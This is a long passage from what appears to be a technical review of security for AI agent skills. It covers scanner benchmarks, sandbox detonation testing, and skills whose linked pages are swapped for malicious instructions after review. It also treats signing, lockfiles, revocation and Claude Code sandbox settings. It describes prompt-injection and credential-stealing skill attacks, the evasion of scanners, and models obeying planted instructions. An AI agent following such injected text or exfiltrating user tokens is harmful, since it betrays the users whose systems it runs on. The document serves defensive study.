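The choice of test data can reverse the scanners' ranking. On the 703 real attacks alone, VirusTotal caught 87.9%, more than AI-Infra-Guard. Two accounts had published 569 of those skills, and 609 of the 703 delivered malware, which antivirus engines are good at recognising. Among the real skills that stole credentials, VirusTotal caught only 9.1%. A scanner that performs very well against ClawHavoc may therefore be of little use against a skill that attacks through instructions. AI-Infra-Guard's performance also dropped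 on such attacks, though less sharply. In the full benchmark, it caught 99.2% of attacks in code but 74.8% of those in text.

A scanner's results can also depend on the language model it uses. When Ning and colleagues ran Cisco's scanner on their self-changing skills, it caught 68.8% of them with Opus 4.7 but only 5.2% with GPT-5.5.

Researchers have repeatedly altered malicious packages so that scanners pass them, which is the main argument for testing behavior instead. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillDetonate, which has a live agent use the skill in a sandbox. When the agent or a script tries to read a sensitive file, such as one holding passwords, it gets a unique label instead of the contents. SkillDetonate then follows that label through the agent's text, files and programs. If the label reaches a network address that isn't on an approved list, it reports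 a theft. It also reports programs from untrusted sources and writes outside permitted folders. If the skill writes new instruction files for itself during the run, the agent has to follow those as well.

Ji and colleagues removed these features one at a time. Removing the labels raised false alarms from 2% to 16%, because a harmless skill that reads a private file and then uses the network looks much like one that steals data. Without the step that follows new instruction files, detection of skills that produced their real instructions only during the run fell from 95.3% to 30.0%.

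The low false-alarm rate of 2% is based on little data. The test included 50 benign skills in three versions each, and three of the 150 runs raised an alarm. Ji and colleagues didn't run SkillDetonate on popular real skills, many of which legitimately install software from the internet. The file-reading scanners were tested on 4,000 such skills, so the table makes SkillDetonate look more precise than anyone has shown it to be.

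Ji and colleagues also compared SkillDetonate with Cisco's scanner on the 622 real skills. Before any alteration, Cisco's scanner caught 98.6% and SkillDetonate 87.6%. After alteration, Cisco's rate dropped to about 10%, while SkillDetonate's stayed between 84% and 91%. They label the scanner "static", but it used about 5,600 tokens per skill, so it was probably using a language model. This would explain why its 98.6% is so close to the 98.2% that *MalSkillBench* reports for the model-assisted version on nearly the same skills; the version without a model did far worse in that test. A scan takes about 21 seconds and SkillDetonate takes 153, so it makes sense to scan first and then run SkillDetonate on whatever passes.

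Zenity's AI Total, launched on 6 August 2026, also judges a skill by comparing its behavior with its stated function. Zenity gives no detection or false-alarm rate. The Paperclip copies show that the method can find real attacks, but the number it missed is unknown.

### What a test run can observe

A test at time 0, like a review of the files, covers at most f(P, R(0), u). If SkillDetonate had tested AIR's skill before AIR replaced the page, the correct verdict would have been that the skill was harmless. That verdict would have stood after the replacement, because Ji and colleagues intend SkillDetonate to run once per skill, at installation.

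Their definition of a malicious skill also leaves out a pure skill shell, because it requires that the package's own contents produce the harmful behavior. Some of the misses in their test were real skills that depended on outside servers. If a server had shut down by the time of the test, the skill did nothing harmful and passed. In most of the other misses, the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't follow it. The sandbox then had no harm to detect, although a different agent might have obeyed.

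A test run of a skill shell is still useful because it records addresses that appear only when a script runs, which a reader of the files could miss. Someone can then check who controls those addresses, or repeat the test later. Repeating the test shortens the gap between check and use but does not close it, whereas continuous monitoring in deployment observes the content that the user's own agent receives.

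### Experiments that change what the agent receives

No published experiment appears to have kept a skill's package unchanged, replaced a page it links to between sessions, and measured both the agents and the detectors. *SkillLifeBench* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It gave 14 models the same request and permissions twice, once under normal conditions and once after changing something the skill or tool relied on.

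In 89 of the tasks, the change was an attacker's instruction in the content that a tool returned. For 11 of the 14 models, the attack never succeeded in a run where the model completed the user's task, though it could have succeeded in runs where the model failed the task. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the attack succeeded in half the runs in which the model completed the task. These results are encouraging, but the attacks came from AgentDojo, a public benchmark from 2024, so developers have had two years to train models against attacks of that kind. The tools also returned content such as messages and records, not setup instructions that a skill had told the agent to follow.

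Another 60 tasks changed a skill's stored code, version or permissions. In one case based on a real OpenClaw update, the agent could select the repaired version of a skill while a saved reference kept running the old one. GPT-5.6-Sol and Sonnet 4.6 had tied at 82.0% on the tasks with altered tool content, but here GPT-5.6-Sol completed 96.7% of the tasks without achieving the attacker's goal, and Sonnet 4.6 completed 56.7%. A model that resists planted instructions may therefore still handle an altered skill unsafely. The newer Sonnet 5 scored 88.3%, so Ning and colleagues' figures for Sonnet 4.6 may already overstate the danger with current models.

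In the earlier notation, an agent's behavior at time t is f(P, R(t), u), which doesn't depend on R(0). An agent that starts each session afresh can't know that the page has changed, so it should respond to a replaced page exactly as it would to one that had been harmful from the beginning. The replacement deceives the reviewer and the scanner. Researchers could therefore use one session to measure how often such agents comply, but they need a second to measure detection, which makes the second session the most important part of the missing experiment.

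There are exceptions, such as when an agent keeps notes from earlier sessions, or when a user who had a good first experience has told the agent to stop asking before it runs commands. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) tests a related case, in which one skill has the agent save harmful content in a file and another skill uses it after the conversation history has been erased. Both skills' packages were changed for the attack, so this isn't a skill shell either.

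It is still unknown how often agents comply with instructions on a linked page, even when they have no memory. Most models in Zhang and colleagues' test did well against instructions in tool content, which they have reason to distrust. In *SkillHarm*, attacks in a skill's own files succeeded between 27% and 86% of the time when the files were harmful from the start. A setup page is outside text, like tool content, but a skill the user installed instructs the agent to follow it, so the rate could plausibly be close to either result.

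An attack's success probably also depends on what the page asks for. *Trojan Horse* (2026), a study of poisoned code repositories, took repositories that had already made an agent leak information and replaced that request with one to delete files, changing nothing else. The new request worked in 18 of 51 repositories with Claude Code and Opus 4.8, and in 16 of 41 with DeepSeek V4-Flash. So a page that gets agents to run a script that sends an email address may often fail if it makes a cruder demand. *Beyond the Payload* (2026), another study of poisoned repositories, found that Codex was the most vulnerable agent and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 the most resistant. Attacks succeeded most often when the user asked the agent to run tests.

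### The missing experiment

An experiment to settle these questions would use skills that load a web page or package from a sealed network whose content the researchers control. Each agent would use a skill once with the original content and again, in a later session, with one of four versions of that content. The skill's own files would keep the same content hash throughout. Any "harmful" script would only leave a mark for the researchers to find.

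| Content in the later session | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | Normal task success, and false alarms when nothing has happened |
| Harmless rewrite or new release | False alarms caused by ordinary maintenance |
| New harmful instruction in the text | How often the model obeys something it can read |
| Same text, but the script or package it names is now harmful | How often harm occurs when the model sees nothing new |

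For each run, the researchers should record whether the agent fetched the content, read it, and complied with it. Otherwise an agent that skips the page will look safe, as Opus 4.7 partly did. They should give some agents the harmful version in their first session, to show whether a good earlier experience makes agents with a memory more trusting. A content hash of everything fetched would let them match each action to the version that caused it. Zhang and colleagues found that similar records of which code had run helped two small Qwen models repair altered skills, raising their success rate from 49% to 66%.

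Detectors would need testing at several points, with a package scan and a sandbox run both before and after the remote content changes, and a monitor during the session. The second package scan would serve only as a control. The second sandbox run and the monitor could do better, but whether people kept them switched on would depend on how often they raised false alarms on harmless rewrites. *RuntimeTickets* (2026) is a good model for this part. It tests a monitor on up to 60 pairs of skills, one harmful and one benign, and reports that no attempted attack got through and no benign run was blocked. But even 60 benign runs without a false alarm would be consistent with a true rate of almost 5%. To show that the rate is below 1%, researchers would need about 300 harmless changes with no alarms.

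Running time is unlikely to be the obstacle. Testing 50 skills in four versions on eight agents, with three repetitions, would require 4,800 pairs of sessions. If each session took 153 seconds, the average for SkillDetonate's runs, the experiment would take about 17 days on one machine, or less than a day on 20.

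## Signing, pinning and revocation

Hashes and signatures show very reliably whether content is the same as what somebody approved. This is a narrower test than detection, which is meant to identify harmful content. How much hashes and signatures help against a skill shell depends on which content they cover.

### How a publisher signs a skill

SHA-256, the common method of computing a content hash, always gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in a file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. For a folder, a program can hash every file, list the file names and hashes, and hash the list. The result, H(P), represents the whole package P.

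To sign the package, the publisher combines H(P) with a private key k that only the publisher holds:

σ = Sign(k, H(P))

The publisher releases the signature σ with the skill. A user's software recomputes the hash from the files on disk and checks it against σ with the publisher's public key. The check fails if anyone has changed a file or signed with a different key.

NVIDIA signs its own skills, and its *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes a signature file at the top of each skill's folder that covers everything else in the folder. To check a skill, a user needs the folder, the signature file and NVIDIA's certificate, which establishes whose signature to trust. The strict check also fails if someone has added a file. Users can tell the software to ignore extra files, but that seems unwise for a skill because an agent might open them.

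The instructions have users download the certificate from NVIDIA's skills repository on GitHub. An attacker who took over that repository could replace the skill, the signature and the certificate together, and a new user would see a valid signature. Someone who had saved the real certificate earlier could detect the replacement by checking the new signature against it.

A valid signature proves that the key's holder approved a skill's exact bytes and that nobody has changed them since. NVIDIA warns that "signing does not prove a skill is safe". A dishonest publisher can sign malware, and so can anyone who steals an honest publisher's key.

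Badhe and Tiwari tested a rule-based check of this kind on newly submitted skills. It covered signatures, hashes, version history, permissions and suspicious code patterns. It rejected no harmless skills but admitted 52.9% of the malicious ones. In three of the six attack types, the attacker omitted the signature, altered the files after signing, or submitted an older, vulnerable version. In the other three, the skill misdescribed itself, hid instructions or requested too many permissions, and its signature could still be valid. If the types were equally common, a check that caught all of the first three and none of the others would admit 50%, so the result is about what one would expect.

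Adding a language model to review the skill's meaning cut the admission rate to 7.9%, but the combined check rejected 20% of the harmless skills. The rules alone accepted every harmless skill, but that result depends on honest authors signing their work. Few do, so a registry that required signatures now would have to reject nearly all skills.

### A linked page that changes on day 30

Suppose a publisher signs a skill that sends the agent to a setup guide on a website. On day 0 a reviewer reads both the skill and the guide and finds nothing wrong. On day 30 someone replaces the guide with harmful instructions. The user's software checks the signature again, and the check still passes because it uses only P. A signature check on AIR's skill would have passed for the same reason.

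Now suppose the package also contains a lockfile, a list that fixes each outside item to one exact version by its hash. The reviewer records H(R(0)), the hash of the guide on day 0, and the publisher signs the package with the lockfile inside. Before the agent receives the guide, the software checks whether

H(R(t)) = H(R(0))

On day 30 the two values differ, so the software withholds the page.

| | Day 0 | Day 30 |
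|---|---|---|
| Hash of the signed package | 7c1e… | 7c1e… |
| Signature | Valid | Valid |
| Hash of the guide in the lockfile | 93ab… | 93ab… |
| Hash of the guide as fetched | 93ab… | d204… |
| With the signature check alone | Agent reads the guide | Agent reads the harmful version |
| With the lockfile check as well | Agent reads the guide | Software withholds the guide |

This result follows from how hashes work and needs no experiment, but it depends on three conditions. The signature must cover the lockfile, or an attacker who can change the installed files could also change the recorded hash. The product must enforce the check, because an instruction in SKILL.md to compare hashes would leave the decision to the model. The software must also give the agent the same bytes it hashed. If it downloads the guide once to check it and again to read it, the server can send a different version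 each time, which leaves a check-to-use gap of a few seconds.

Many web pages also contain a date, an advertisement or a visitor code that changes on every visit, so their hashes would never match. Hashing works better for plain text files. If a file is in a Git repository, its address can specify one commit (a saved state of the repository), and Git derives the commit's name from its contents. Vercel's design skill could load its rules from a fixed commit.

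The recorded hash covers only the guide. If the guide tells the agent to install the latest version of a program, an attacker can replace the program without changing the guide. The lockfile therefore has to include everything the guide leads the agent to load, directly or indirectly.

As with pinned packages, an attacker who writes a skill won't add an honest lockfile, so a registry or employer has to create one during review and block anything not listed in it.

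### The cost of 156 approvals a year

A hash check can't distinguish a corrected spelling mistake from an attack, so someone has to review every change. If a skill links to three pages and each changes once a week, that means 3 × 52 = 156 reviews a year. At ten minutes each, they take 26 hours for one skill.

If 5,000 users each had to approve all 156 changes a year, they would face 780,000 approvals in total. If one of the 156 were malicious and equally likely to arrive at any point in the year, a user would on average approve about 78 harmless changes first. Li and colleagues expect prompts this frequent to make people approve everything unread, as happened with early Android permissions. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* makes the same prediction for people who approve an agent's actions. Both predictions are based on experience elsewhere, and neither paper tested its prediction on users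 of skills.

Waiting for approval can also make a page unavailable. The old page can't be recovered from its hash, so if nobody kept a copy, the skill can't use the page until someone approves the new version. If pages change weekly and approval takes two days, each page would be unavailable for two days out of seven.

### Stronger designs and what they cost

Several designs aim to preserve the benefit of the lockfile with fewer approvals, or to protect parts of the skill that the lockfile doesn't.

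| Design | Effect when the guide changes on day 30 | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval tied to the package's hash | None | A new approval for every skill update | Argument |
| Re-approval after large changes | Catches it only if the check includes the guide and the change is large | Misses small edits and flags honest rewrites | Measured on simulated skill updates |
| Pinned software packages | None on the guide, but blocks later package releases | Security fixes arrive late | Long used in ordinary software; argument for skills |
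| Guide copied into the package | Agent reads the day 0 copy | The copy goes out of date | Argument |
| Signed list of remote resources | Blocks the new guide unless the list's signer approves it | Managing keys, and trusting the signer | Argument |
| Curated registry | Depends on whether the registry also controls the guide | Staff time and slower releases | Deployed, but not measured against this attack |

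Li and colleagues think that tying approval to a content hash requires changes to the specification and the products. It would also interrupt users at every update, so they suggest asking for approval again only when a change exceeds a set threshold. Until then, they suggest products at least show users a list of changes before the skill runs again.

The threshold is hard to set. Badhe and Tiwari's test of updates flagged 37% of harmless changes, and the attacks it missed were added instructions that altered the text too little. At the same false-alarm rate, a reviewer would still have to look at about 58 of the 156 page changes. An attacker could also spread a large change over several small ones. Comparing each version with the last one a person approved, instead of the one just before it, would catch some of these attacks. Requiring approval for any new address, program or permission,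 however small the edit, might work better still. Both suggestions rest on reasoning rather than test results.

Li and colleagues say that requiring pinned versions of software packages would stop the deferred-dependency attack without breaking any legitimate use. That is a little optimistic, because a pinned package doesn't get security fixes until someone updates the pin. Pinning only the formatter in SafeDep's example might also not be enough, since the formatter may install other packages. A full lockfile records a hash for the formatter and each of those packages.

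Someone also has to choose the next version to pin. One skill on skills.sh, which helps developers pin the tools they use on GitHub, has the agent look up the latest releases and read the release notes in the public repositories involved. The Snyk audit on skills.sh's *pin-github-actions* (2026) rates the skill a medium risk because this outside text could influence which versions the agent pins.

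Copying the guide into the package is the simplest solution for content that rarely changes. A scanner can read the guide, the signature covers it, and every revision becomes a visible package update. The skill's author may need permission to copy someone else's documentation, though, and the copied guide can still link to other pages.

With a signed list, the publisher keeps the addresses and hashes in a separate file and signs a new version whenever a page changes, so users don't have to reinstall the skill or approve each edit. If a stranger hijacks the guide on day 30, the hash won't match and the software blocks it. The design doesn't protect users from a dishonest publisher, who can replace the guide and sign the new hash.

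A draft standard led by the internet company Cloudflare has a more limited version of this idea. According to specification.website's *Agent Skills Discovery*, a website publishes an index of its skills with an address and SHA-256 hash for each. Checking the hash can reveal that a downloaded skill differs from the one indexed. But someone who controls the whole website could change both the skill and the index, and the hashes don't cover pages the skills load later.

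### Curated registries

A curated registry moves the approvals from thousands of users to a few reviewers. If its staff reviewed the three pages that change weekly, they would make 156 decisions a year for all 5,000 users. They could also serve the approved copies from their own server while they checked each new version.

NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* describes how the company checks skill packages for its catalogue. Each skill goes through a security scan, a search for duplicates in the catalogue, and a trial in which agents attempt a set of tasks with and without it. NVIDIA considers a skill unready if it doesn't improve the agents' work, even if it passes every security check. The skill's author also completes a "skill card" that names the owner and describes the known risks. NVIDIA signs the folder only after these steps.

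The signature covers the whole skill folder, but NVIDIA scans only part of it, leaving out evaluation material and some other files, so a signed file may not have been scanned. The required documents also don't include hashes of remote pages, although NVIDIA lists fetching remote content among the things a skill can make an agent do. A signed skill from this catalogue could therefore still lead an agent to the replaced guide on day 30.

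A company can run a similar internal registry and add the missing step by copying or locking every page. It would need staff to do the reviews, and employees would wait longer for new skills. They might then bypass the registry by installing skills from elsewhere, unless the company also restricted what their agents could load.

### Levels of verification

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* proposes that agents treat even signed skills as untrusted until someone has verified their behavior. Each skill would carry a signed, machine-readable manifest listing its signer, version, security classification, permitted actions and level of verification. The version number could only rise, so an attacker couldn't reinstall an older signed release once the agent's software has encountered a newer one. The software would also keep a list of accepted signers and limit what each may vouch for.

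The proposal has four levels of verification:

- **Unverified:** a person must approve every action that the software can't undo, such as sending an email.
- **Declared:** a trusted signer has examined the skill, and the software automatically approves the actions in its manifest.
- **Tested:** the skill has also passed a test in which the software's log of approved actions matched what changed on the computer.
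- **Formal:** a mathematical proof shows that the skill stays within its declared actions. The paper calls this level aspirational.

This would reduce prompts without treating a signature as proof of good behavior. On day 30, if the replacement guide told the agent to run a program the manifest didn't mention, the software would normally stop and ask for approval. But if a setup skill had declared that it runs an installer, the software would approve a matching request automatically. The guide could also have the agent write false information to a file the agent is allowed to edit. According to the paper, its log check can't detect harmful content written to an approved place.

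The "tested" status has the same weakness as a signature because it applies to a particular version of the package and remains when the guide changes.

In the 27,000 simulated runs of the paper's largest experiment, the log check raised no false alarms and detected every fault that the software introduced as a test, including actions that bypassed approval and log entries for actions that never happened. The experiment tested whether the log matched the changes on the computer, so it provides little evidence about signing or remote content. The author works for Enclawed and derived the proposal from the company's software.

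### Lessons from The Update Framework and Sigstore

Ordinary software distribution has dealt with stolen keys and false updates for much longer. The Update Framework (TUF), a widely used design for update systems, divides signing among several roles. The root role specifies which keys are trusted, the targets role lists the approved files with their hashes, and the snapshot role records which versions of those lists belong together. The timestamp role regularly signs a short statement of which snapshot is current.

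A thief who steals only the timestamp key can keep users on old software for a while but can't make them accept a new malicious file. The system can require several people to sign for the most important roles, so one stolen key isn't enough. Version numbers prevent a return to an older release, and every statement has an expiry date, so a user's software can detect when someone is withholding updates.

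Sigstore mainly addresses the difficulty of managing signing keys. A publisher proves their identity, for example by logging in to an existing account, and receives a certificate that is valid for only a few minutes. The publisher signs the software, Sigstore records the signature in a public log, and the publisher can then throw away the key. Someone who takes over the publisher's account can still sign malware, but the signature will appear in the log, which helps only if the publisher or someone else monitors it.

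Most of this could carry over to skills. NVIDIA's signature format already builds on Sigstore's, although the check NVIDIA documents relies on NVIDIA's own certificate and doesn't include consulting a public log. A registry could put both the skill and the guide on a TUF list of approved files, and ideally serve its own copy of the guide. It could then approve a new guide without changing the skill, and an expiry date would show when a user's list was too old to trust.

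Detecting the change on day 30 doesn't require understanding the guide. Li and colleagues correctly object that these systems verify files without interpreting natural-language instructions, but that becomes a difficulty only after detection, when someone has to decide whether to approve the new text.

### Withdrawing a skill that people have installed

Removing a skill from a registry doesn't affect installed copies, as the Paperclip takedown showed. Li and colleagues explain that an agent runs its local folder without checking an authoritative source, so revocation would need a separate channel to the installed copies.

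A revocation notice would have to identify what it withdraws, and a name is too easy to change. A content hash matches every exact copy, whatever its name, but not a copy with even one character changed. For a skill shell, the notice should also identify the harmful page or package, since the skill's author may be innocent and other skills may load the same content.

The registry would sign each notice, and agents would check regularly for new ones and refuse to load a withdrawn skill. The signed list of notices would need an expiry date, as in TUF, so that an attacker couldn't keep a withdrawn skill in use by blocking updates to the list. The system would also need rules for who may issue notices and how a publisher can appeal, because a false notice could disable a popular skill for everyone.

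In the earlier invented example with 5,000 installations, the installed copies made about 38,600 more harmful runs in the 27 days after the skill was delisted. Suppose the registry had also issued a notice at the moment of delisting, and every installation checked for notices once a day, at evenly spread times. The copies would have kept running for half a day on average, making about 715 harmful runs in total. But if a tenth of the copies never checked, those copies alone would have made about 3,860. Persuading every product to check would therefore matter more than making the checks very frequent.

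Revocation also has to work separately from ordinary updates. GitHub (2026) launched a tool for installing skills that lets users pin a skill to an exact version. Its update command skips pinned skills, which keeps out a malicious new release but also leaves the pinned version in place if that version is malicious.

GitHub's tool helps trace copies because it writes the source repository, version and folder hash into SKILL.md, which is copied along with the skill. An attacker can edit that record, so it isn't proof of origin. The tool also appears to conflict with NVIDIA's signatures. If it adds these lines to a skill that NVIDIA has signed, the file no longer matches the signature, and a strict check of the installed folder should fail.

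Revoking a stolen signing key also invalidates honest skills that the publisher signed before the theft. A dated public log can help identify those earlier signatures. Revoking skills already in use is harder. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* says the software should remove them from a running session the next time the agent requests a controlled action, but leaves the details as an open problem. No deployment or experiment has yet shown how well revocation would work for skills.

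### What skills and registries supported in late 2026

In late October 2026, the Agent Skills specification still had no header field for a hash, signature, lockfile or revocation notice.

GitHub's installation tool, released in April as a public preview, came closest to ordinary package management. It can pin a skill to a named release or an exact commit. Publishers can also make releases immutable, so even an administrator can't alter them. GitHub says users who pin such a release are "fully protected" if someone takes over the repository, but this protection covers only the files in the release, not any page or package they load. GitHub doesn't verify the skills and warns that they may contain malicious scripts.

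Users have to request pinning. According to GitHub's *gh skill install*, users who don't specify a version get the latest tagged release or, if there isn't one, the current state of the repository's main branch. Two people who run the same command a week apart can therefore get different versions of a skill.

NVIDIA regularly signed skills in its own catalogue, which it updates daily from its product teams. The main documented protection on skills.sh and ClawHub was still scanning, and it is unclear how far either supported pinning, signatures or notices to installed copies. Li and colleagues report that no marketplace tied publication to a verified identity. Signatures would be less useful on such marketplaces because users could tell that the same key had signed two releases but not whose key it was.

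Li and colleagues want the specification to require pinned dependencies and content integrity checks. They also want a shared set of tests for the products, which already differ in whether they act on the allowed-tools field. A new field for the hashes of remote pages would also need such tests. Without them, the same lockfile could block the replaced guide in one product and have no effect in another.

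## Restricting what a skill can fetch and do

A lockfile helps only if somebody has recorded which version of a page is acceptable, and most skills have no lockfile. A user or company can also limit what the agent may fetch and what it may do afterwards. Limits on fetching can keep a remote payload R(t) from reaching the agent, and limits on what it does afterwards shrink A, the set of actions the payload could misuse.

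### One request, from the skill to the outgoing data

Suppose a marketer asks an agent for a landing page, using a skill built like AIR's. The agent reads SKILL.md and requests the setup page it links to. That page enters the model's context with instructions to use an installer, so the model issues a command to download and run one. The installer then reads files on the computer and sends some of them to a stranger.

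A control can act before the fetch, when the fetched text enters the agent's context, before a tool runs, or when data leaves the system. Earlier controls prevent more harm because the agent never sees the malicious page, but later ones cover more attacks, including skills like TrojanPony's that contain their own malware.

Besides warning about dependencies that change, Anthropic recommends using skills only from trusted sources, in a passage that ramimac.me quotes. The advice is sound, but it leaves users with little to do if a page linked from a trusted skill later changes hands, while technical restrictions still apply in that case.

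### Egress allowlists

An *egress allowlist* lists the only network destinations that an agent or its scripts may contact. Software outside the model blocks requests to any host not on the list, even if the model has been persuaded by a page to make them. A list that contained Google's documentation but not AIR's lookalike address would have stopped AIR's test on the first day, when the page was still harmless.

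Li and colleagues suggest that products block connections to any host a skill hasn't declared, once the specification makes such declarations binding. But the skill's author writes the declaration, so an attacker would declare their own site. Rashidi found the same weakness in research on coding agents, where every enforcement mechanism surveyed depends on the policy's writer being honest.

A reviewer can still use an author's list to see which hosts to investigate. If a stranger hijacks an honest skill's setup page, the list can also stop the stranger's script from sending data to an unlisted server. But the list should be a request for access, which the user or employer grants or refuses.

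Even a carefully chosen list has trouble with hosts that publish other people's files. Code-hosting sites are the most common kind of outside address PromptArmor found, so blocking GitHub would disrupt many skills. But anyone can put a file on GitHub, and the criminals behind ClawHavoc used it for their Windows downloads. A filter that checks only the hostname can't tell Vercel's design rules from an attacker's file in another repository. To allow a single repository, it would have to decrypt the traffic and check the full address.

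Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands includes an allowlist of hosts. According to Anthropic's documentation in October 2026, the list starts empty, and Claude Code normally asks the user the first time a command needs a new host. The filter checks the hostname that a program supplies and doesn't decrypt the connection by default. Anthropic warns that sandboxed code may therefore be able to reach hosts that aren't on the list, and that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let code send out stolen data.

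A more important gap for skill shells is that the sandbox's list doesn't apply to WebFetch, the tool Claude uses to read web pages, which follows separate permission rules. An agent could read AIR's replaced page even if the list were empty. The list would matter only when a command tried to download the script. To put everything behind one boundary, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox runtime.

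### A proxy that serves approved copies

A proxy is a program that handles network requests on behalf of others. It can store a copy, c, of each page that a reviewer has approved and return that copy whenever an agent asks for the page. The agent's behavior is then

B(t) = f(P, c, u)

which doesn't depend on R(t). The reviewer's findings therefore keep describing what the agent receives, and a replacement on day 30 has no effect unless someone approves it. The page also stays available during the review, which a hash check alone can't ensure. The proxy can keep a dated copy of every rejected version too. That would preserve the evidence that investigators of a replaced page usually lack.

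Many companies already keep stored copies of software packages on an internal mirror. They may have to build an equivalent for web pages themselves. Claude Code lets a company replace the sandbox's built-in proxy with its own, which Anthropic describes as a way to inspect, filter or log traffic. Such a proxy could presumably also serve stored copies of pages, but it would have to decrypt the connections. It would also have to do all the filtering, because Claude Code's domain lists and approval prompts don't apply to traffic sent to it. The proxy covers only sandboxed commands, so a company would have to handle WebFetch separately.

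The proxy freezes whatever it stores. That is tolerable for setup instructions but defeats the purpose of a live exchange rate.

### What a label on fetched text can do

A product can label fetched text as untrusted before the model reads it. The label is only more text in the context window. It may help if developers have trained the model to distrust text labeled this way, but the model can still follow instructions on the page.

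The label is more useful if the surrounding software acts on it. Once untrusted text has entered the session, the software could require approval before the agent runs a program, opens a private file or contacts a new host, however the model interpreted the page. Rashidi describes a related system, the Open Agent Passport, which checks each tool call against a fixed policy before it runs. Under a strict policy, it reportedly cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0%. That result depends on the enforcement software not being compromised, and the researchers constructed the attacks themselves.

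Li and colleagues think malicious text is easier to deal with on a fetched page than in SKILL.md, because a product can treat everything from outside as untrusted and clean it first. They expect the overhead to be manageable for most skills but report no test of this. Skill shells make this defense harder than they acknowledge, because the skill tells the model to follow the page. Vercel's design skill, for example, would be useless if the model ignored the rules it fetched. A sensible compromise is to let fetched text guide choices within the task, such as which headings or colors to use, but not justify any new access.

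### Commands that run before the model reads the skill

In Claude Code, a skill can contain shell commands. Claude Code runs them and replaces them with their output before the model sees the skill's text. This feature, called dynamic context, has ordinary uses, such as adding the latest code changes to a skill that summarises them.

Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (May 2026) reports finding a skill that offered to rank people's use of Claude Code and sent the user's GitHub access token to the site's operator. The researchers redirected the upload to their own domain and tested the skill with Opus 4.6, which recognised the theft and refused. They then moved the theft into dynamic context. Claude Code ran it before the model had read anything, so the token had already been sent when Opus refused to execute the skill.

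The refusal wasn't dependable either. In later tests of the skill, Opus 4.7 repeatedly ran it without identifying the theft. Datadog Security Labs doesn't give the number of runs and cautions against treating this behavior as a fixed property of the model. Still, the tests show that a newer model isn't necessarily safer for a given skill.

Dynamic context also makes labels on outside text ineffective. If one of these commands fetches a page, the page's text is inserted into the skill's own instructions, and the model may get no indication that it came from elsewhere.

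Users can be exposed to skills they never chose to install, because Claude Code also loads skills from a project's own folders once the user has agreed to trust the project. Some of these are in subfolders that a hurried reviewer would miss. An administrator can turn off dynamic context commands for users' personal skills and for skills from projects, plugins and added directories. These commands don't work in claude.ai chats or through the API, according to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*. Anthropic's sandbox documentation is about commands that Claude runs, so an administrator shouldn't assume without testing that the sandbox restricts commands that run before Claude is involved.

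### What allowed-tools does in practice

Despite its name, the allowed-tools field in a skill's header loosens control in Claude Code. Anthropic describes it as a list of tools that Claude can use without asking permission during the turn that invokes the skill. Tools not on the list remain available under the user's normal rules. This supports Pandey and colleagues' reading of the field over Li and colleagues'.

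Claude Code has another field, disallowed-tools, that does remove tools while a skill is active. It isn't part of the shared specification, and claude.ai rejects uploaded skills that include it, so authors can't use it everywhere. It also doesn't protect against dishonest authors, who will leave it out.

### Sandboxes and least privilege

A sandbox limits what a program can reach while it runs. Anthropic says it has to restrict both file and network access, because a compromised agent could otherwise send out private keys over the network, or use unrestricted file access to escape the sandbox and regain network access.

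Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and doesn't run natively on Windows. Even when it is on, its default settings would leave the marketer fairly exposed. Claude Code asks for approval the first time the script connects to the attacker's server. If the marketer agrees, Claude Code allows that host for the rest of the session, and in the sandbox's default mode the script then runs without further approval. The script can write only to the project folder and a few other places, but it can read most of the computer, including files that hold passwords and keys, and send them to the approved host.

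*Least privilege* means giving a program only the access its task requires. A landing-page skill doesn't need cloud passwords or the keys to a company's servers. The simplest way to protect them is to run the agent under an account or in a container that doesn't have them. Claude Code can also stop sandboxed commands from reading particular files, but it has no built-in list, so users have to name the files.

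Another option is to mask access tokens. Sandboxed commands get a meaningless placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real token when a request goes to an approved host. A stolen placeholder is useless on its own, but unless the user specifies which hosts may receive the token, the proxy supplies it to every host on the allowlist. If the skill author's site is on that list, a script could send the placeholder there and the author would receive the real token. The user should therefore restrict each masked token to the one service that needs it.

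Several other settings matter for a skill that downloads things:

| Claude Code setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `strictAllowlist` | Refuses unlisted hosts instead of asking the user |
| `allowManagedDomainsOnly` | Accepts only the administrator's list of hosts |
| `allowUnsandboxedCommands`, set to false | Stops Claude from retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox |
| `failIfUnavailable` | Prevents Claude Code from starting if the sandbox can't run |
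| `disableSkillShellExecution` | Turns off most dynamic context commands |

The third setting stops Claude Code from rerunning a command outside the sandbox, which a user's existing rule allowing that command would otherwise approve. Without the fourth, Claude Code runs commands unprotected when a required component is missing.

A sandbox reduces the damage even when every earlier check fails. Li and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security company Cato, in which a skill for making GIFs downloaded ransomware and encrypted the user's files. Most of those files would probably have survived if the script had been able to write only to the project folder. Claude Code's sandbox also blocks commands from writing to Claude Code's skill folders, which should hinder the skills in *SkillHarm* that modify themselves. But Claude's file-editing tool works outside the sandbox, so it needs a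 separate permission rule.

Anthropic says the shell sandbox alone isn't enough for unattended runs. Containers have weaknesses too, and Rashidi cites a benchmark in which capable models found and exploited flaws that researchers had deliberately left in them. A well-maintained container should be harder to escape, but that isn't a reason to leave valuable keys inside.

### Blocking downloaded code

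A stricter rule is to run code from the network only if someone has approved that exact version. This would have stopped both AIR's script and SafeDep's malicious package release.

Listing forbidden commands is a poor way to enforce the rule, because there are many ways to make a computer do the same thing. Rashidi reports that an automated system found working bypasses for 69.0% to 98.6% of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, depending on the kind of bypass. These were laboratory bypasses rather than observed attacks, but few of the lists would have stopped a determined attacker. It is safer to permit only known programs and to get packages from an internal mirror.

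The rule doesn't cover a page containing instructions for the agent to misuse tools already on the computer. For example, an instruction to attach a private file to an email involves no downloaded code.

### Separate approval for consequential actions

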